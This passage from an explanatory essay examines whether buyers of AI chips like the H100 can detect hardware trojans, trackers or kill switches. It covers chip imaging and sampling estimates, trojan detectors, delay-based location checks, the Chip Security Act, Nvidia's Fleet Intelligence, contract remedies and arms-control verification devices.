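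The new comparison method still improved ordinary inspection. It found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three that the blue team had missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because bright specks in the images looked like vias. The calculations ran on a laptop. The 2023 team had suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the missed changes, but a conventional algorithm found them.

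It could not reliably distinguish the perfect lookalikes. To show why this matters, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, versions of a small open-source processor in which a few swapped cells disabled the checks that keep ordinary programs out of protected memory. The swaps needed no new wiring, so an inspector using images like those from 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Functional tests might have caught this trojan because it was always active, but one with a rare trigger would be harder to find.

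Sharper images of the same layer therefore cannot solve the whole problem. The researchers expect newer generations to have even more lookalikes, although they tested only one 28 nm library and nothing newer. Designers can address this by avoiding lookalike cells. Excluding the nine types involved in the 28 nm matches increased a test design's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A buyer could ask a vendor to confirm that it had taken this precaution. The precaution would make tampering at the factory easier to detect, but it would not show that the vendor's own design was free of hidden functions.

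Ordinary images can also miss changes to a chip's doping, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. In 2013 Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson described trojans that alter only the doping and leave the shapes of the transistors and wires unchanged. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that certain electron-microscope techniques can reveal these changes. Dorschel and colleagues think these techniques could also distinguish some of the lookalike cells, but they expect good images of this kind across a whole die to be expensive and difficult to obtain.

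### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so a laboratory can see the inner layers without stripping them one by one. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough for the smallest structures, so researchers use a technique called ptychography. They move the chip through the beam in tiny steps, record how it scatters the X-rays at each position, and calculate an image from the overlapping patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

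In 2019 a team led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The journal *Engineering* reports that a wide overview took 30 hours and a close-up took another 60. The close-up covered an area 40 micrometres square to a depth of 4 micrometres. The team polished the silicon underneath down to 20 micrometres, though it did not have to cut out a piece of the chip. A buyer could hardly put a GPU back into service after such polishing. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) reports that the instrument can scan flat samples up to 12 millimetres square.

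The same institute later achieved a resolution of 4 nm, but only on a sample less than 5 micrometres wide that researchers had cut from a chip with an ion beam (Paul Scherrer Institute, *New X-ray world record*). Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour. The upgrade has since taken place, and *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics for the part of the facility that images chips.

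The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes an X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that produces a three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day, with a resolution below 20 nm on a microelectronics sample. The department warns that radiation from long scans can damage chips.

Few buyers have a synchrotron, and smaller equipment is much less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an old 130 nm chip with a modified electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scan took just over ten hours and had a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, though the researchers estimate that two hours would have given a comparable image. They had to thin the chip until only six layers of circuitry remained, so the method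 would not have left a working product.

### How long one AI processor would take

The H100's main die measures about 814 square millimetres. If the published speeds held across the whole die, the time for one instrument would be

time = (die area ÷ area of one scan) × time for one scan

For the 2019 X-ray method, this gives (814,000,000 µm² ÷ 1,600 µm²) × 60 hours, which is about 30.5 million hours, or 3,500 years.

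| Method | Published scan | Time for one H100 die |
|---|---|---|
| SEM, lowest layer only, 28 nm chip | 0.962 mm² in 36 hours | 3.5 years |
| X-ray, 18.9 nm resolution | 1,600 µm² in 60 hours | 3,500 years |
| X-ray, 4 nm resolution | About 20 µm² in 40 hours | 190,000 years |
| X-ray, 4 nm resolution, with the hoped-for speed | About 20 µm² in 1 hour | 4,700 years |

These figures are rough, and some are too low. The H100 is made on a much newer process than the 28 nm chip, so the SEM images would need to be finer. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the estimate from 3.5 years to about 14. The H100's package also contains stacks of memory chips and a silicon base that connects them to the main die, and someone could alter those too.

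X-ray methods are far from practical for a whole GPU, even with much faster scanning. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) reached 273 square micrometres a second for flat images in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*. At that speed, a single view of an H100 die would take about 35 days, and a three-dimensional picture needs views from many angles. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

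Electron microscopy is more promising for buyers who can afford it. At 1.5 microseconds per pixel, with pixels 5 nm wide, a single beam would need about 19 months to image one layer of the H100. The fastest microscopes scan with up to 91 beams at once, which would cut this to about six days. Fifteen layers would then take about three months, plus the time for preparation and overlapping images. Such a microscope costs more than a million dollars, which a government or a large technology company could afford.

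Published research is well behind this. *SoK* (2026), a review of 20 years of chip reverse engineering, found only four publications on chips at 22 nm or below, and none on the newest type of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Companies such as TechInsights reverse-engineer chips commercially, so the publications probably understate what specialists can do.

A buyer could also inspect only the most worrying circuits, such as those that control power and start-up. At the speed of the 28 nm test, inspecting one square millimetre would take about 37 hours. But the buyer would need a reliable map of the chip to find those circuits, and an attacker could put the trojan somewhere else.

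### How many chips to open

SEM inspection destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction p of the delivered chips is altered and the buyer opens n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of chips are altered, a buyer needs to inspect 299 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, because the probability that all 299 are unaltered is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. This assumes that the inspection always recognises an altered chip.

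| Share of chips altered | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% (300 in a million) | About 10,000 |

The number of samples needed depends little on the size of the delivery unless the delivery is small. For a batch of 1,000 chips with ten altered ones, about 258 samples would be enough, but the buyer would lose a quarter of its purchase. If inspectors detected only half of the altered chips they examined, the buyer would need 598 samples instead of 299 from a large delivery. At six days per chip, photographing just one layer of 299 H100s would take a 91-beam microscope about five years.

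The buyer must also choose the samples itself, from the order it wants to check. If an attacker altered only the units going to one military data centre, opening chips from a university's order would not reveal the change. Even a clean sample from the right order can't prove that any particular chip still in use is unaltered.

Targeted changes to the silicon are probably less common than this arithmetic might suggest, because factories print all copies of a chip with the same set of masks, the patterned plates that define the circuits. Giving 1% of the chips a different circuit would require at least one altered mask, used on separate wafers. It would be easier to put the hidden circuit in every chip and activate it on a few through fuses or firmware. The buyer would then need to open only one chip to photograph the circuit.

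A hidden function that a vendor builds into all its chips is hard to recognise in photographs of the silicon. It looks like an ordinary group of gates among billions of others, and the buyer has no clean chip to compare it with. The buyer would have to reconstruct the netlist and work out what the gates do.

### Detectors trained to spot trojans

Machine learning might help with that search. Researchers have mainly developed machine-learning detectors for designs that have not yet been manufactured, for example to help a chipmaker check circuits bought from another company. These detectors examine the RTL or netlist and flag suspicious parts. Unlike equivalence checking, they do not need a clean version of the design.

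*TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) represents a chip design as a graph of signals and operations, with lines showing which depend on which. A neural network repeatedly combines information about each point in the graph with information about its neighbours, then predicts whether the design contains a trojan. The researchers report a precision of 98.66%, so nearly all the designs it flagged had trojans, and a recall of 92.30%, the share of infected designs it caught.

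These scores come from only 51 designs. The test group had 11 of them, nine with trojans and two without. In a single run on that group, each missed trojan would lower recall by 11 percentage points, and two clean designs are far too few to measure the detector's false alarm rate.

The high share of infected designs also makes the precision look better than it would be in practice. With nine infected designs for every two clean ones, a detector with 92.3% recall could reach 98.66% precision while wrongly flagging about 5.6% of clean designs. If only one design in 100 had a trojan, only about 14% of the designs the same detector flagged would be infected.

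The trojans in such collections may also be easier to find than real ones. In one example from *TROJAN-GUARD*, a trojan in a small processor counts common instructions and triggers its payload once the count passes 100. That would happen almost immediately in normal use, so ordinary testing would reveal it. A real attacker could also run its design through the published detectors and revise it until none raised an alarm.

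Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, address some of these problems. They argue that earlier learned detectors often lack training data and generalise poorly to other designs. Their system needs no examples of trojans. It rewrites the netlist with a single type of gate, learns which connections are typical of that design, and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. An engineer then checks the top of the list. The researchers tested it on designs with up to 9.87 million points, much larger than earlier methods could handle. But modern chips can have billions of gates, and checking the top 1% of a billion gates would mean inspecting ten million.

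Harmless circuits can resemble trojans if they are rarely active, such as those that switch off idle parts of a chip to save power or exist only for factory tests. A vendor could exploit this by hiding a shutdown function in the power-management circuits, where engineers expect to find logic that turns things off. A detector may rank this function as less suspicious because its connections look normal.

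A buyer that wanted to use these tools without the vendor's help would first have to recover the netlist from photographs. *SAMSEM* (2026), which presents an AI model for tracing wires in SEM images, warns that this requires almost error-free results and that dust or careless stripping can hide important connections. The model was trained on images of 14 different chips because images vary greatly between microscopes and settings. If the software misread one gate in a million, a netlist with ten billion gates would contain 10,000 errors, many of which a detector might flag as suspicious. Photographing those places on a second chip would resolve errors caused by dust, but not errors where the software consistently misreads one type of cell as another.

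## When the vendor's own government wants to locate the chips

Images of a chip's circuits stay accurate for the life of the chip, but the vendor can change the firmware after the sale, and its government can change the law. By late 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips, one of the functions China had accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20. The requirement was meant to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China.

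### Measuring distance with a signal

The best-known method is delay-based location verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with the kind of secret key it uses for attestation and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

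Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer, because a smuggler could use radio links, which are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the nearest part of mainland China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds can't be on the mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out the mainland. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

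The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one reveals little about its location. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. If a chip is 300 km from the server but the cable is 900 km long, the signal needs 9 milliseconds for the round trip. If equipment adds another 5 milliseconds, the chip will appear up to 1,400 km away, even by the fibre calculation. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

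The check reveals the chip's identity, its approximate region and that it is switched on. It doesn't reveal the chip's data, and it can't stop the chip from working. It also can't find a chip whose owner blocks the messages, and it depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key, as researchers have done with Intel and AMD server processors, could keep an ordinary computer near the landmark to respond in place of a GPU in another country.

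Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a global system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Its researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. These sums are small for the industry, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

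The method is much less alarming to a foreign buyer than a kill switch. A buyer that controls its own network can refuse to take part, although a law could penalize refusal.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other members from both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would oblige the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls, to require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips sent abroad.

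On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended chip security bill by voice vote, which does not record how individual members voted (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

The committee's text gave the department more time and discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions and compares them with the original text. Rehman is not a lawyer and wanted a stricter law.

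| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it, within two years of the assessment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

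If the act became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and any stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The March text allows the basic mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it need not be in the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections of the data centre, statements by companies and location signals. Commerce would choose among them, and one would be enough. An isolated data centre could therefore comply through inspections alone, if Commerce agreed.

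The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A buyer in Malaysia that kept its existing chips would probably not have to add anything to them, but reselling them to another Malaysian company could bring them under the rule.

Supporters of the act say it rules out kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.

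The Action Fund overstates the clause's effect when it concludes that the act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. The clause would stop officials from using this act to demand a kill switch, but it would not prevent a vendor from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law. The clause's quoted wording also covers only mechanisms that interfere with a chip's work, so it would not rule out one that copied data without slowing the chip.

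The clause is also hard to reconcile with part of the original Senate bill. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group that opposes the act, section 4(b) required the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The group argues that manufacturers would in effect have to install a kill switch. This also goes too far, since the section called only for a study. But the concern was reasonable, because under the original wording Commerce had to require any stronger mechanism it judged appropriate.

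*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 congressional leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the Senate's annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

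The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of press reports. The bill had not passed as of 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it, but both chambers were expected to adopt it within days. Early press accounts of the final text covered sales bans and smuggling but did not establish whether the kill-switch clause had survived, so buyers will need to check the enacted law.

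### Arguments over the act

The Action Fund mainly argues that location checks would be much less intrusive than opponents suggest. It says the checks would need only a software update, would run separately from the chip's calculations and would use existing attestation channels. The chip's owner would control the software. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. It argues that without a way to verify locations, the United States must either accept such smuggling or restrict sales to whole regions. A buyer in a country with a smuggling problem might therefore get more chips by agreeing to the checks.

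This is a good argument for buyers who mainly want American permission. It is less reassuring for buyers who fear the American government, because a function that needs only a software update can be added to chips already in use. The owner's control would also be limited in practice, since an owner that switched off a legally required check might lose its supply of new chips.

The Action Fund also says the system could locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Light takes little more than half a millisecond to travel that distance and back, so to prove the chip is that close, its reply would have to reach the server within that time, not counting the time the chip takes to sign it. This might work with a server near each large data centre. With a few hundred servers around the world, the system would more often show only the country or region, which is usually enough to detect smuggling.

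On privacy, the Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which resembles the original bill. The March text went further and called for a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. If Commerce had chosen location signals for a buyer's site, a network fault or a decision to work offline could therefore lead to a report about an honest buyer.

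The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In July 2025 it and other industry groups had asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. The Action Fund replied that this was circular because the industry opposed deploying the technology and then objected that nobody had tested it at scale. Both sides are partly right. A demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how often the system would wrongly flag chips across thousands of data centres, but the longer deadlines in the March text leave time for trials.

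The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a different objection. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so the group thinks an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive American systems are, or even disable them. The risk that an attacker could disable systems depends heavily on the design. Software that only signs replies should not be able to stop a chip, although a coding mistake could still let an attacker into the surrounding system. The risk of revealing locations is harder to dismiss, because location records would be valuable to a spy even if the chips themselves were secure. The March text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

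The group also points out that a chip's location does not identify its user. A GPU in Singapore might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a shell company training models for a Chinese customer. Location checks therefore cannot detect a customer in China who rents a legally located chip over the internet, though they could still detect chips that smugglers physically move.

The group's claim that the mechanisms would require extra components and more power is true of some hardware designs, but it hardly applies to a chip that only has to send an occasional signed reply. Its warning about sales is more convincing. Foreign customers may object to American tracking even if it is harmless, and some may turn to Chinese suppliers.

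### Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the act, Nvidia developed a tool that does some of what the act would require. In December 2025 it introduced an optional service, later named Fleet Intelligence, and presented it as a way for data centres to find overheating machines, control energy use and spot failing parts. Customers would install a program, called an agent, that could read information about a GPU but not change its settings. Nvidia promised to publish the agent's source code.

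The full release followed in May 2026. Nvidia said the agent collected data on GPUs, their host computers and network connections, then sent it to Nvidia's cloud. Customers could save a sample of the output or read the source code to see what the agent collected. The service was free and included daily integrity checks through Nvidia's attestation service. These checks worked on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H20, H100 and H200.

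The May announcement did not mention smuggling. It presented the ability to group machines by physical location as a convenience for operators viewing a large fleet. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters after the December announcement that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but the company would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

NVIDIA announced the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026. In the announcement, it described Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports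 that the service estimates location partly from communication delays, though NVIDIA's own announcements do not describe the method.

In Senate testimony three days later, Huang said Nvidia had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", which is hard to reconcile with how the company had presented it to customers. The public record does not show whether the tool had both purposes from the start or Nvidia found a second use for a monitoring product when it came under political pressure. In either case, a customer who installed the agent in May to watch for overheating could not have learned from Nvidia's announcement that it was also an anti-smuggling tool.

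The agent's open source code is useful evidence because it lets a customer check that the program only reads data and see what it sends. The code does not show what Nvidia does with the data afterwards or who Nvidia shares it with. A read-only program can also track a chip, because reporting the chip's location does not require changing anything on it.

The data can reveal more than a location. The Action Fund, which argues that location checks are comparatively harmless, notes that power measurements could reveal when a company is training AI models. At a neocloud, those measurements may cover the work of tenants who never dealt with Nvidia and may not know the agent is there.

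Some companies may welcome the requirement. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. Under rules issued in November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, so customers there may see tracking as a condition of getting the chips.

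### What Nvidia told Congress

Nvidia had long resisted tighter controls, so the requirement was a reversal, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Huang was due to face lawmakers over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China.

Huang's position had also changed. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the Senate hearing he said that, regretfully, he did believe computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The change shows how little a buyer can rely on a chief executive's general assurance, even about facts important to the company. It does not prove that the earlier statement was dishonest, since new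 evidence may explain the change.

Foster's account of Nvidia privately calling chip tracking feasible raises a similar problem. He says the company's representatives put nothing in writing, and as a co-sponsor of the act he has an interest in presenting it as practical. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop", which makes Foster's account more plausible but also less revealing.

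The account fits with the industry association's objections if Nvidia's engineers meant that they could build the system and the association doubted that it would work reliably worldwide. The engineers apparently saw no technical barrier, which is the important point for a foreign buyer. If there is none, the main barriers to location checks are commercial and political, and those can disappear quickly.

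Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, he told *MIT Technology Review*. The system would verify a chip's licence before the chip could connect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a related proposal from the research organisation RAND, in which each licence would allow a limited amount of processing before the chip needed a new one. Either scheme would in practice give the licence issuer a kill switch.

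### A true statement with a short life

Nothing in this history shows that Nvidia's earlier denials were false. The H20 may have had no kill switch in August 2025, and Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software publicly. But the denials describe Nvidia's products as they were when it issued the denials, and a buyer may use a chip for five years or more.

Suppose a buyer is certain that a chip is clean on delivery but sees a 5% chance each year that a new law or update will add a function it does not want. Over five years, the chance that this happens at least once is

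1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The 5% is only an example. No inspection on the day of delivery can reduce the 23%, because the risk comes from later decisions.

Huang told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." This is an ordinary legal duty for a company, but it means that any promise Nvidia makes to a foreign customer holds only while American law allows it. Scott asked whether American technology companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

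Nvidia is also creating a national security team, whose members have government experience and will deal with the intelligence community. A cautious foreign buyer will notice this, although a company under investigation over smuggling has good reasons to create such a team, and contact with intelligence agencies does not imply that the agencies influence chip design.

Governments have tried to compel vendors before. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of its iPhone software so the FBI could get into a dead gunman's phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. The courts never settled whether they could force a company to sign such software. A vendor may successfully resist an order, but a buyer cannot know in advance whether it will.

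Switching to a vendor in another country changes which government the buyer has to worry about. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so an Indian or Brazilian customer would have the same concern about a Huawei chip.

Open legislation that lets American officials require location checks may slightly reduce the risk of secret trackers, because officials would have less need to hide them in shipments. A buyer might reasonably conclude that its chips are less likely to contain a secret locator but that a future update is more likely to include a public one.

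### Warranties, notice and control of updates

A warranty is the easiest remedy to write into a contract. The vendor could promise that its chips contain no undisclosed way to locate, disable or slow them, and that no later update will add one. The promise about updates matters because most of the risk described above arises after delivery.

Even a continuing warranty has limits. The buyer has to discover the hidden function and prove that the vendor is responsible. If a vendor would owe $100 million but had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost would be $10 million, which is unlikely to outweigh a government order backed by criminal penalties. Contracts also often excuse a party when the law prevents it from performing, and sanctions could block the payment.

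A better clause would make the vendor pay without the buyer having to prove fault. Nvidia can't control whether Congress requires a kill switch, but it could promise to buy the chips back at an agreed price if that happened. The buyer and vendor would then share the financial loss, and the vendor would have a reason to oppose such a law. The refund would not replace the buyer's lost computing power, though, which could matter far more during a conflict.

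Disclosure duties would require the vendor to warn customers before it changed what an update does, what data it collects or who receives that data. They should work well for public measures such as the Chip Security Act. Under such a duty, Nvidia would have had to tell existing users directly if it planned to use Fleet Intelligence against smuggling. But notice helps only if the customer can act on it, and a neocloud that has built its business on Nvidia's chips and software can't switch suppliers in a few weeks.

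Secret orders are a harder case because the vendor may be barred from disclosing them. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and British law barred Apple from confirming it. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, which at least told them that their protection had changed. Some companies regularly state that they have received no secret orders, so that customers can suspect one if the statement stops appearing. This "warrant canary" is a weak signal because a company may drop the statement for another reason, or a court may forbid the company to stop publishing it.

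Control over updates protects the owner better because it does not depend on the vendor keeping a promise. If new firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, and the chip actually checks both, the owner can test an update, compare it with other customers' copies or have someone review it before signing.

A second signature cannot protect the owner from open legal pressure. The government could make updates a condition of new export licences, and the vendor could withdraw support from customers who refuse. The owner would at least know about the change and could choose between accepting it and losing future supplies. Foster's planned licensing system could remove that choice on new chips, because a chip designed to stop working without a licence would not need an update to do so.

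A buyer negotiating with Nvidia in late 2026 would do best to ask first for control of updates, and then for a duty of notice and a buy-back clause to cover what technical control cannot. Nvidia could agree to the duty of notice most easily. Control of updates would require changes to its chips, and a buy-back clause could leave it facing very large claims if Congress changed the law for all its foreign customers at once.

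## Hardware that two rivals could both check

Contracts and owner-signed updates still leave the buyer with a chip that it did not design and cannot fully inspect. Another approach is to assume that neither side trusts the other and build a device simple enough for both to check. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing it

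Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. Measuring its radiation could settle this, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore place the detector behind an information barrier, a set of electronics that processes the secret data and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

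The host, who owns the warhead, worries that this device will leak the measurement. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green for a dummy warhead. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. A foreign buyer of AI chips is much like the host, because it has secrets to protect from the device. American officials who want exported chips to report their location are closer to the inspector, because they need to know that the reports are genuine.

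Each side wants to be the last to examine the device, since whoever handles it last could alter it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this:

1. The two sides design the device together and make several identical copies.
2. The host examines the copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home.
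4. The inspector takes the second copy apart.
5. Both sides test the first copy together and then use it.

The copy that measures the warhead never leaves the host's territory, so it can't carry secrets away. The host can't predict which copy the inspector will open. If there are ten copies and the inspector opens one, the host's best strategy is to rig five. It succeeds only if the inspector uses a rigged copy for the measurement and opens a clean one. The chance of this is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector opens three copies, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. These figures assume that the inspector always recognises a rigged copy.

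MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that both sides would have to guard the copies closely, which could be cumbersome and expensive. Testing the device is also difficult because a realistic test needs several kilograms of nuclear material inside the host's facility.

Britain and Norway agreed on a joint design, built two prototypes from it in 2009, one in each country, and completed another system in 2010 (UK Government, 2012). According to the UK Government's account of its verification programme, they used radioactive cobalt-60 as a stand-in to avoid spreading weapons secrets, so the two teams could discuss every technical problem freely.

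Even so, thirty years of research had produced no system that satisfied both sides, according to Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). They blame a lack of trust in the electronics.

### Old processors and loose components

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Engineers designed it in the 1970s, when nobody expected it to be used for inspecting warheads, so it is very unlikely to contain a hidden function for that purpose. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, mapped its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

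The old processor is fast enough because the task is simple. The device counts the gamma rays in twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those from a trusted warhead:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the reference count. An object passes if the total is below an agreed limit. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a reference source and 150 of a slightly different one, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, each measurement would take two or three minutes.

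In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) removed the processor. Their circuit consists of about 500 separate components, such as resistors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size. The equipment sends a pulse of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, so the arrival times reveal which isotopes the object contains. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed periods and shows the total on a row of lights. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

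Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal, so the host knows that a leak would have to start in one of them. Either side can X-ray a part, test it or cut it open. Many of the parts are common types that anyone can buy, so it is hard for an attacker to predict which ones will end up in an inspection device.

Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still tamper with a part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out how many parts to test, and their analysis leaves out the detector, the power supply and the cables.

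### Why GPUs are harder

An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. Its buyer also can't switch to a 40-year-old design, because training AI models takes enormous computing power. The buyer wants the newest chip available, and the vendor already knew who its likely customers were when it designed that chip.

Random selection works well for warhead inspections because the inspector needs only one working device and can open the others. A company that buys 10,000 GPUs wants to use nearly all of them, so it can open only a small sample, and any altered chips outside that sample would go into service.

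Arms control also has a safeguard that chip sales lack. MacArthur and colleagues point out that the host of one inspection is usually the inspector at the next, which discourages both sides from abusing their position. Nvidia and its foreign customers don't swap roles in this way.

### Moving the checks off the AI chip

The 2025 RAND paper by Baker and colleagues applies similar thinking to possible international agreements on AI, such as an agreement to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. It describes six mostly independent ways to check whether a country is keeping its promises.

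| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip signs records of the work it has done | The checker must trust a complex chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between machines | The fastest links are hard to tap |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did | Measurements are imprecise |
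| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's AI chips are secure enough for the first of these. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Hardware security academics told the RAND researchers that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Stronger protections can make a chip slower or delay its release, so vendors have commercial reasons to compromise on security.

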